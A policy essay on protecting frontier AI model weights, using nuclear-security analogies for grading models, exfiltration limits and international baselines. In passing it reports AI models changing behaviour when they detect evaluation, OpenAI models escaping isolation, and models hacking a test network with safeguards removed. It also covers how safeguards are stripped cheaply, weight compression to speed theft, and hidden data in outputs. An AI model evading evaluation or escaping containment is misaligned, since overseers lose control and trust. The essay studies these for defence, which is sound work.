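In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest test network. Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research, and its designers did not plant a way in. The models had to gain administrative control of the research systems without human help. Both succeeded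 in every completed run, including all 12 by GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for a GPT-6.2 Astra run, and 42.6 hours and $429 for a GPT-6 Astra run. Both are within the time and budget that RAND sets for its weakest class of attacker, the Level 1 amateurs.

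This does not mean that amateurs can now break into OpenAI. The test conditions made the attack easier in several ways:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, which remain on in the public versions.
- The network had automated protection, but no security staff or AI system to respond to the attack.
- Some of the Windows protections were off for technical reasons, and the software lacked recent updates.
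- A mistake in the setup let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer computers.

The network was also small and, unlike most companies' networks, used no cloud services. But Zorz points out that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could have improved the models' results.

The result weakens the link between an attacker's budget and skill, on which RAND's classes depend. A small criminal group using such a model without safeguards might manage operations that used to need a team of experts. To do so, it would first have to defeat the safeguards or steal the weights. Poor protection of current weights could therefore make future weights harder to protect. Defenders can use the same models to find their own weaknesses, but they have to fix them before an attacker finds them.

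### What is public and who withholds the rest

General advice on AI security is mostly public, while companies keep most of the details of their own defences:

| Subject | Public | Withheld, and by whom |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | RAND's five classes and their rough resources | Current intelligence on who is targeting a company, by governments and the company |
| Controls | The draft Level 5 standard and companies' general descriptions | Network plans, the commands that need two people and the names of custodians, by the company |
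| Compliance | Frameworks that SB 53 requires, with redactions | The redacted passages, by the company |
| Vetting | The levels and general checks in the Level 5 standard | Individual results and most of the current practice, by the company |
| Incidents | What companies choose to announce, and California's yearly summaries from 2027 | Individual reports, by the company and the government that receives them |

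SB 53 lets a company redact its published framework to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Readers can therefore see that something is missing, but they have to trust the company's reason for removing it.

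Outsiders can learn more if a company gives some of them inside access. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, independent specialists who have access similar to an employee's, and Amodei wants legislation to require them. An evaluator could check whether two people actually approve each copy of the weights, which no published framework can prove. But evaluators with that much access would also be insiders, so the company would have to vet them as carefully as its own staff.

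## Whether model weights can be graded and guarded like nuclear material

The nuclear table gives the strongest protection to the stocks that would do the most harm in a thief's hands. The argument for treating model weights the same way has four premises:

1. Frontier weights are rare and costly to make.
2. Their theft could do great harm.
3. A regulator can rank models by that harm.
4. Stronger protection can follow a higher rank.

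If all four conditions hold, an international table could divide AI models into categories, as the IAEA's table does for plutonium. The cost and the danger are easier to establish than the ranking or the means of protection.

### Cost and danger

RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. If the trend continues, training runs will cost billions and then tens of billions of dollars, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. A thief avoids this expense and mainly needs chips to run the stolen weights on, whereas someone who steals plutonium still has to build a bomb. RAND puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

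A model's rarity is less secure than its cost, because one theft could make a rare model common. A thief can share stolen weights and still keep them, as can everyone who receives a copy, whereas giving away a kilogram of plutonium leaves the thief with a kilogram less.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), an American export rule, warned that advanced models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. There is now direct evidence of the cyberattack risk. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

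GLM 5.3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights. A criminal has no need to steal a closed model that can do no more than GLM 5.3. The harm from a theft therefore depends on how much more the stolen model can do than models that are already public.

### Stand-ins for kilograms

Kilograms work for plutonium because a bomb needs a certain amount of it. A model has no equivalent quantity, since a file twice as large is not twice as dangerous. A regulator could use one of these instead:

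| Measure | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, the number of operations used in training | The developer knows it before training starts | A poor guide to small, modified or efficiently trained models |
| Dangerous capability in tests | Closest to the harm itself | Available only after some training, and the model may perform differently when tested |
| Training cost | Fairly easy to audit | Reflects the owner's investment more than the danger to the public |

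Compute is the most convenient measure for grading models. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. But Gomes (2026) points out in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that the most dangerous changes to a model can need almost no compute. In one experiment, ten training examples costing less than $0.20 were enough to compromise a model's safeguards. The threshold also becomes outdated as better training methods get more capability from the same number of operations, whereas two kilograms of plutonium are as dangerous now as they were in 1975.

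Capability tests come closer to measuring what matters, but they are harder to trust because a model's behaviour can change under inspection, while plutonium's weight does not. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, recent models can detect that they are being evaluated and change their behaviour, and full access to their weights and training logs does not solve the problem.

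A developer can also make a model less dangerous without making it smaller. The Chinese company Moonshot AI deliberately reduced the ability of its Kimi K3.1 Pro to write working exploits before releasing the weights (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). A table based on compute would put the versions from before and after this change in the same category.

Cost is the weakest of the three. It helps predict who might attempt a theft, because a rival saves more by stealing an expensive model. But it is a poor measure of danger, since an expensive model can be harmless and a cheap imitation of a dangerous model can be dangerous.

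A model's provisional category should probably depend on compute, and its final category on capability. RAND similarly suggests that strict protection could apply by default to potentially risky models that nobody has assessed yet. Testers should switch off a model's safeguards before assessing its capability, because a thief could remove them.

### An illustrative table

A simple version could have three categories, with letters to distinguish them from the nuclear ones and protection based on RAND's Security Levels:

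| Category | What the weights would add to public models, without safeguards | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| A | The ability to do harm that now takes a state's resources, or to automate most AI research | Level 5, or as close as current equipment allows |
| B | Substantial help with serious cyberattacks or weapons | Level 4 |
| C | Little except commercial value | Level 2 |

A new model trained with more than 10^26 operations would start in Category A and move down only if tests justified it. A modified copy would start in the same category as the original.

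GPT-6.2 Astra, a frontier model, compromised AISI's hardest test network in every completed run, so it belongs at least in Category B. Whether it belongs in A is debatable, because no staff were defending the network. Under the table's criteria, it would stay in A until a test against active defenders showed that it usually failed. OpenAI and a regulator might still disagree about how realistic that test was, much as physicists and the nuclear industry disagree about HALEU.

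Suppose a company retrains a copy of a Category A model for customer service, and the copy does badly on hacking tests. The retraining took very little compute, so a rule that counted only the extra operations would put the copy in the lowest category. But most of the original's abilities may still be in the weights. Gomes cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that a few dozen examples can remove safeguards within minutes. Restoring a skill that training has erased could take much more work than removing a refusal, so testers should try to restore the copy's hacking skills before they lower its category. The IAEA advises similar caution with diluted plutonium.

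The open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro has been public since 4 November 2026, and RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a public model. Users still need to know that nobody has tampered with their copy. But if Moonshot kept a version from before it reduced the model's hacking skills, that version could belong in Category B.

The last case reveals a flaw in the table, because a company could avoid the cost of protecting a Category A model by publishing it. The table would need a separate rule about which models a company may release. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* opposes a ban on open models but argues that their developers should have to reduce the risks to acceptable levels, like everyone else.

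A rule on releasing weights might be challenged in the United States on free-speech grounds. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

### How soon a category expires

A closed model's weights would fall to a much lower security category once an open model matched its capabilities. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this delay by taking each open model's score on a general index and finding the first public closed model to reach it. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 days when its weights were released. Other major open models were between 71 and 175 days behind at release.

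How far open models lag behind the most capable models depends on the test. On its own index, the research group Epoch AI finds an average gap of four months since January 2026. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. None of these figures measures dangerous capability alone, and an open model could catch up in general knowledge long before it caught up in hacking.

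Companies also have stronger models they have not released. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and sells access to it from March, and an open model matches it in June. Stealing the weights in January gives the thief a five-month lead, which shrinks to one month if the theft happens in May. Protection is therefore most valuable before release, when the public may not know the model exists.

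The American export rule of January 2025 controlled the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, but exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Each new best open model would have raised the threshold for control and ended controls on the closed models below it. The government never tried this. It announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally removed the category for weights in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

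In June 2026 the US government also tried naming models individually, requiring a licence before any foreign person could use Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that Anthropic disabled both models worldwide because it could not check every user's nationality in real time. A list of names is clear, but it goes out of date quickly. By December, Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 and 5.2.

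An international table would work better if it gave the test for each category and left the list of models to national regulators. Even an expired category would be of some use as a warning. NTIA, a US government agency, observed in 2024 that closed models are good indicators of what open models will later be able to do. A Category A model therefore gives governments a few months to prepare for an open model with the same abilities.

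### Theft that leaves the original behind

A nuclear facility can discover missing plutonium by taking stock, but a company cannot discover a copied model file this way because the original is still there. It has to look for evidence of copying in access records and network traffic, and an intruder who can alter those records may leave no other sign.

Recovery is even less useful. If police find stolen plutonium and its weight matches the loss, the danger is over, but if they find a drive of stolen weights, the thief may still have other copies. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that a company also can never recall weights it releases on purpose.

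A mark hidden in the weights could at least help trace a leak, much as nuclear forensics helps trace seized material. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, embedded a code that records when and where a copy was made. Adding the code took a tenth of a second, and they could still read it after further training. They did not test it against deliberate attempts to remove it. The mark also helps only if the stolen copy is found, and an intelligence service would probably keep its copy secret.

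With weights, nearly all the effort therefore has to go into preventing the copy or interrupting it.

### Delay from the size of the file

Interrupting a copy is possible because the files are large. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Shen (2026), in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*. At four to eight bits each, they take up 1.4 to 2.8 terabytes. A two-terabyte file contains 16 trillion bits, and dividing by the speed of the connection gives the time a thief needs to send it:

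| Speed of the connection | Full file | If compressed 16-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 17 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 28 hours |

At the higher speed, the copy could be gone before the morning shift arrives. At the lower speed, staff have more than two weeks to notice. They can also respond much faster than staff at a nuclear site, because cutting a connection takes seconds, while the police may need half an hour to arrive.

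Brown and colleagues found that thieves could compress weights 16-fold or more if they were willing to repair the damage with further training. At 16-fold compression, a theft that would have taken 18.5 days takes 28 hours. If staff have a 10% chance of noticing the theft each day, the thief's chance of finishing unnoticed rises from about 14% to nearly 90%. To restore the original delay, the company would have to limit outbound transfers to 625 kilobits per second.

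The 16-fold figure may be too pessimistic for a frontier model. Brown and colleagues tested it on two much smaller models, and the larger one lost considerably more accuracy. Companies also often store weights partly compressed, which leaves a thief less to gain from compressing them further. But a company that calculates its delay from the full file size will still overestimate that delay.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends limits on outgoing data, like Anthropic's, to make large thefts harder to carry out or easier to detect. These limits don't stop an employee from leaving with the weights on a two-terabyte drive in a pocket. Exit searches, like those at a plutonium store, address that risk.

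A server that answers customers has to send data out. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) tested a way to check whether a model's answers contain hidden data. It concluded that such checks could slow the theft of weights enough to matter but would not stop small secrets from leaving, and some of a company's most valuable secrets are small.

### Ideas that leave in someone's head

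RAND observes that a model's architecture, its basic structure, can leave "in the mind of an engineer", and that more people need to know the architecture than need access to the weights. The United States could classify the most important AI research, as it does nuclear weapon designs, and require security clearances and approval before publication. Secrecy would matter most for a method that greatly reduces the cost of training, because a rival could use it to make up for a shortage of chips.

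Most AI research has many more peaceful uses than bomb design does. The same training method might improve a medical model and a hacking model. Tech Policy Press' *AI Export Controls Need a Touchup, Not an Overhaul* argues that American leadership rests partly on openness and that international teams produced many of the most advanced models. A clearance system could exclude some of the researchers who built the models it is meant to protect.

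Secrecy can also make the technology more dangerous. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) warns that rules meant to prevent the spread of bioweapons may be increasing the risk. If an AI company hid a flaw in a common safety method, other developers would keep relying on that method.

Classifying particular results therefore makes more sense than classifying the whole field. A company could keep a cheaper training method to itself, although rivals may discover it independently within months. If it found a way around a widely used monitoring system, it could tell other developers in confidence and publish the finding once they had fixed the problem. It should usually publish a method that makes models more honest, since the public benefits when every developer uses it and a thief gains little from it.

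### An asset that can act

Unlike plutonium, a model might help a thief get past the security protecting it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of their isolation without a thief's help.

Weights on a disk do nothing, so the danger arises when a company runs the model, particularly with access to tools. A table of categories should therefore be based on what a model could do to its surroundings as well as what a thief could do with it. For example, a model that can break into a network protected at Level 4 should not run inside one without further isolation, even if its theft would do only moderate harm.

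Because a model can act, it could also help protect its own weights by continuously checking access records for signs of copying. But the company would then depend on the model to report its own misbehaviour, so a separate system or a person should check its work.

### The case for guarding the computing sites

One reply to these difficulties is that states could guard the sites where companies train and run models, which are physical and few. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* projects that by 2030 a single training run could need tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses. Nobody can hide such a site easily or carry it across a border. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered AI chips. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster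 performance and China about 15%.

American policy has moved in this direction. The November 2026 rule that abolished the export category for weights also requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres anywhere that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) explains that cloud computing had made it possible to use American chips without importing them. Physical barriers can keep people from using stored plutonium, but they can't stop a customer from using a data centre remotely.

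The reply is stronger for training than for stolen weights, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, and smugglers can obtain some chips. Gomes describes one network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months. Small models can run on ordinary computers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* also accepts that its case would weaken if developers found much more efficient training methods or could spread training across many sites.

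Even so, grading sites avoids much of the expiry problem. A building that holds a company's best model in June will probably hold its successor in December, so the walls, guards and vetted staff remain useful even if an open model has caught up with the one they were first meant to protect.

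## Whether states could agree on a security baseline for AI

A government could guard the AI companies on its own territory and leave other countries to do the same. But thieves who steal a model in one country can use it against people in any other, so governments have a reason to want a common minimum. An AI counterpart to INFCIRC/225 would be a public text that describes this minimum, while each state keeps the details of its own defences secret. For that to work, five things would have to be at least roughly true:

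- States have an adversary in common.
- Each state with a frontier developer has an authority that can license and inspect it.
- Publishing the baseline helps defenders more than attackers.
- Agreement among states can keep pace with the technology.
- Outsiders can gain assurance without seeing the details.

### Proposals so far

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes four institutions, starting with national regulation. Developers would tell their government how they protect their weights, and the rules would become stricter as models became more dangerous. No company met even RAND's Level 3 at the time, and according to the paper, companies might need help from intelligence agencies to reach Levels 4 and 5. An International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor the national rules. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, states without certified rules could not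 import the most advanced chips. The United States and its allies could also train frontier models in a joint project with extensive security.

The chip agreement would put pressure on states as uranium supply agreements do when they require buyers to apply INFCIRC/225. It would work best on countries that need chips and cannot make them. China is a harder case because the United States already restricts its access to advanced chips. The United States would have to offer China chips in return for good security, although it designed the restrictions to preserve an American advantage.

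Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examine which work rivals could share at an acceptable risk. They find that shared protocols and research on verification, or ways to check that others are keeping an agreement, may be suitable. Shared protocols could include common frameworks for securing model weights. They also distinguish coordination, in which states pursue a common goal separately, from collaboration, in which they work together. A security baseline would mostly need coordination, since each state would apply it at home and Chinese engineers would not have to enter American data centres.

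*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* questions whether an "IAEA for AI" would have anything to measure. It adds that tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. Security inspections avoid part of this problem because an inspector can count the copies of a model or measure the speed of a connection without being as capable as the model. Break-in tests still have a similar limit, since testers who fail to get into a network have not proved that nobody else could.

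### Thieves on the committee

No government that helps write INFCIRC/225 wants a gang to steal plutonium. Model weights are different because RAND's two strongest classes of attacker are states. The United States and China would each help write rules meant to keep out their own spies. Either could argue for weak wording, or accept strong wording and continue stealing.

Rivals have helped each other with security before. Bucknall and colleagues recount that in the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent unauthorized nuclear detonations, with the Soviet Union. Both countries gained from a lower risk of accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive weapons information. Sharing the designs also did not make the Soviet Union harder to spy on. The United States would give up more by helping China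 protect its AI companies, because better security would hinder American spies as well as criminals.

The United States and China still have weaker adversaries in common. A criminal group that stole an American model could use it to attack Chinese hospitals, which would benefit neither government. A baseline could focus on criminals and insiders, roughly the threats that RAND's Level 3 addresses, and let each state decide how to defend against foreign intelligence services.

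A baseline designed to stop criminals would also give some protection against states, because many measures work against both. If two people have to approve every copy of the weights, an employee bribed by a gang or a foreign agency cannot take them alone. AI models are also making skilled attacks cheaper, so a baseline against criminals would increasingly have to cover methods that once required a state's resources.

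Agreement is also harder because China has less to lose from theft than the United States. Anyone can download the weights of several of China's best-known models, while the leading American companies keep theirs private. Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that a baseline was mainly a way to protect the American lead. They would have more reason to join if Chinese companies had stronger models that they chose not to release.

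### A regulator that can inspect

Mitch and colleagues found four elements that were critical in the seven American regimes they studied: an institution with authority and expertise, security requirements, a way to verify compliance and a way to enforce it. Where one of these was weak, gaps in security were more frequent. The study describes four options for AI:

| Option | Who checks the developer | What happens if it falls short | Expected security |
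|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by the government | Government inspectors and testers | Penalties, suspension of operations | High |
| Authorization to sell to the federal government | Outside auditors | Loss of authorization | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Outside auditors | Loss of the certificate, public disclosure | Medium to low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody, under a common standard | Market pressure only | Low |

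The government-enforced option is the closest to nuclear regulation. Congress would create an institute within the Department of Commerce. A developer would register its model and assess its own security, and the model would go into a tier based on its risk. The developer would then submit a security plan for approval and inspection. Afterwards it would face audits and quarterly risk reports, and government specialists would try to break into its systems, the equivalent of mock attacks at a nuclear power plant.

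Mitch and colleagues expect this option to impose the heaviest costs on companies. They do not recommend it for every case, because the choice should depend mainly on how dangerous policymakers think AI is. But people usually want an international baseline because they think the theft of a model could be catastrophic, and Mitch and colleagues think government-led rules could be justified if so.

The authorization option could start sooner because it needs only guidance from the Office of Management and Budget, which sets policy for federal agencies, rather than a new law. However, a developer could avoid it by not selling to the government. An industry certificate would be weaker still, although companies might follow rules more conscientiously if they had written them themselves.

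Other countries have their own gaps. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, as of early 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute could not compel a company to disclose anything or change a model. By early 2025, only three of the EU's 27 member states had designated both national authorities that the AI Act requires. This delay matters less for frontier models because the EU's central AI Office deals with the most capable general-purpose models.

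These gaps are probably easier to close than the conflict between rival states is to resolve. Few countries have a frontier developer, so few would need a specialised inspectorate at first. Governments also have a selfish reason to build one, because they gain nothing when a rival steals their companies' models, whereas they may accept weak safety rules to help those companies move faster. They may still hesitate over security measures that slow research, such as tight limits on outgoing data.

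### What publication would give away

Attackers can already read much advice on AI security, including the draft standard for RAND's highest security level. A capable attacker would learn very little from a shorter, more general baseline.

A baseline could still create a shared weakness if it required every company to use the same product, because an attacker who found a flaw in that product could try the same attack on all of them. Fences and guards differ from site to site, so getting past them at one site helps a thief less at the next.

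AI models also make partial secrecy harder to maintain. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Case Lackner and Kara, 2025) reports on discussions between nuclear security experts and AI developers, organised with the Frontier Model Forum. Case Lackner is the former IAEA official whose advice on revising INFCIRC/225 favoured limited changes. The experts' main concern, which StJohn-Green also raised, was that AI models can piece together scattered public information, perhaps helped by details of another site with the same design. Some questioned how new this was, since older software can also sort through large amounts of data.

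The paper deals with attacks on nuclear sites, but planning applications, job advertisements and suppliers' announcements reveal similar information about data centres. A published list of required equipment would give attackers more detail. The baseline should therefore describe results. For example, it could require that staff be able to stop a theft before a usable copy leaves the building, without disclosing how they would do it.

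Since so few companies would need the baseline, governments could give it to them in confidence instead of publishing it. Outsiders would then be unable to criticize the text, and such criticism improved the American rule on nuclear attackers. Other governments also could not tell what a state had promised, and a smaller company about to train its first frontier model might not know what to prepare for. Publishing the general results seems worthwhile, but the case for publication weakens as the advice becomes more detailed.

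### Slow agreement and fast models

The current revision of INFCIRC/225 should take about ten years, which is far too long for rules about AI equipment. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports an estimate by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on a general index have risen almost twice as fast as before. METR's best estimate of the speed-up is a factor of 1.9, and its 95% range runs from 1.5 to 2.8. An IAEA Implementing Guide takes at least three years to produce. If the new rate lasted that long, the models would improve as much in those three years as they would have in nearly six at the old rate.

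Case Lackner and Kara conclude that a static checklist is not an effective response to changes of this kind. General principles last longer. For example, the text can require developers to be able to defeat the attackers described in a national threat statement, and the state can then revise that statement every few months without changing the rule. The text should leave out fixed figures such as the attacker budgets in RAND's table, which cheap AI attacks have already made less reliable.

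Getting states to agree may be harder than keeping the text up to date. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes that the United Kingdom and the United States declined to sign a statement at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, and that the United States later withdrew from joint testing with other governments' AI institutes. However, the American and Chinese leaders agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, which Bucknall and colleagues cite as an example of rivals cooperating to reduce a risk. That promise was short and required neither side to disclose anything, and a baseline would have a better chance if it were similarly modest.

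Governments could also start as the IAEA did in 1972, by asking a panel of experts to write a first text. Developers could then try it before governments seek wider agreement.

### What reviewers saw inside Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic in late 2026 are a useful test of whether outsiders can trust a conclusion without seeing the evidence. The reviews covered the risks of misaligned models and how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, rather than whether a spy could steal the weights, but they raised the same problem of secret evidence.

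*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low, using the company's internal report, which contained more than the public version. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but examples it had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

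METR had much more access for its next assessment. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen people and studied internal data. They took no payment, although Anthropic gave them free use of its models. Anthropic could again redact anything that was not public, but this time METR had the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted information.

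METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.

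*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, and the difference in wording shows why the private version mattered. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public wording was consistent with this estimate, but many readers would probably have imagined a lower number.

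METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

A government that had read only Anthropic's public reports would therefore have been too confident about both the monitoring and how close the company was to its threshold. The reviews corrected some of this overconfidence without revealing the underlying evidence. They also gave outsiders more information than the IAEA does when it announces an advisory mission in a press release, because METR published its disagreements and disclosed how much was missing.

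METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, was less heavily redacted. Except where the report notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. A review of security against theft would probably need redactions closer to those in the November assessment, because its most informative evidence would be a list of weaknesses.

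Readers still have to trust METR's interpretation of the secret evidence, and METR itself found that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as a condition of access but wants Congress to see the full report, by subpoena if necessary. Cleared legislators or auditors could then check METR's judgement, as American auditors have checked the secret description of nuclear attackers.

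A government can use subpoenas and trusted evaluators to check an AI developer's security within its own country, but checking a developer in a rival country is harder. The Chinese government cannot subpoena Anthropic and has little reason to trust an American evaluator, and Anthropic would be very unlikely to admit Chinese reviewers. Research on verification might eventually let rivals check a few simple facts, such as whether a data centre's outgoing traffic stays below an agreed limit. Until then, they would have to rely mostly on each other's published laws and their own intelligence.

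### A possible design

A workable arrangement could separate what rivals can agree on from what only allies would share. It might have four parts, each of which depends on different premises:

| Part | Who sees it | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Public outcomes | Everyone | States share some adversaries, can agree on general wording and lose little by publishing it |
| National threat statements | The national authority and the developers it supervises | The authority can license, inspect and test developers |
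| Detailed annexes | A group of allies and their developers | The allies share their main adversaries and can revise the text quickly |
| Voluntary reviews | Reviewers see the evidence, the public sees their conclusions | Outsiders can gain assurance without the details |

The public outcomes would apply to all states that accepted them. They could be as short as this:

- The developer knows where every copy of its most dangerous weights is and who has access to it.
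- Nobody can copy or alter those weights alone.
- Staff can detect and stop an outgoing transfer before a usable copy has left.
- The developer reports a suspected theft to the national authority within a few days.
- The authority inspects these measures and tests them with simulated attacks.

The rule on outgoing transfers shows how the public and secret parts would fit together. Suppose a developer's weights take up two terabytes, and the national threat statement describes a thief who can compress them 16-fold, to 125 gigabytes. If staff need two days to notice and stop a transfer, the hardware must limit outgoing traffic to less than about 5.8 megabits per second. The developer would record the two-day response time and the speed limit in its secret security plan. If thieves learned to compress the weights twice as much, the state would change its threat statement and the limit would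 fall by half, but the public rule would stay the same.

States could also agree on the minimum that each threat statement must cover, without publishing any numbers. Each statement might have to include an insider with useful access and a criminal group using the best publicly available AI model. A state that feared a particular intelligence service could prepare for it without naming it.

The annexes would contain tested hardware designs, recent methods of attack and faults in common equipment. Bucknall and colleagues warn that cooperation can expose sensitive information or help a rival catch up, which is a good reason to limit who receives such details. But limiting access would leave developers outside the group easier to steal from, and a model stolen from one of them could harm the allies too. If the allies found a serious fault in widely used equipment, they should tell everyone once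 a fix was available.

Between revisions, security staff could meet informally. Case Lackner and Kara recommend that AI developers and nuclear security experts meet regularly, under a rule against attributing remarks to participants. Similar meetings on protecting model weights could include people from outside the alliance, since attending would not require handing over documents.

The voluntary reviews could adopt METR's terms from November. Reviewers would publish their conclusions and disclose whether any redactions affected them, and the host could not veto publication. A state could choose reviewers from countries it trusted, but it would have to vet them, because they would learn enough to help a thief.

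The design could survive some failures. If China or the United States rejected the public outcomes, allies could still use the annexes. A state that refused foreign reviewers could still run its own inspections. The national authority is much harder to replace, because without one nobody would check a developer's claim to meet every outcome.

Another problem arises when an American developer runs its model in a data centre abroad. Under the nuclear rule, the state where the material is located is responsible for protecting it. For AI, the host state might have no frontier developer of its own, no experienced inspectors and no access to the allies' annexes. The American government could forbid the developer to send its weights there until the host accepted the public outcomes and allowed inspections. The host might reasonably object to enforcing rules it could not fully read. For the most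 dangerous models, it may be simpler to keep the weights at home and let foreign customers use the models over the internet.
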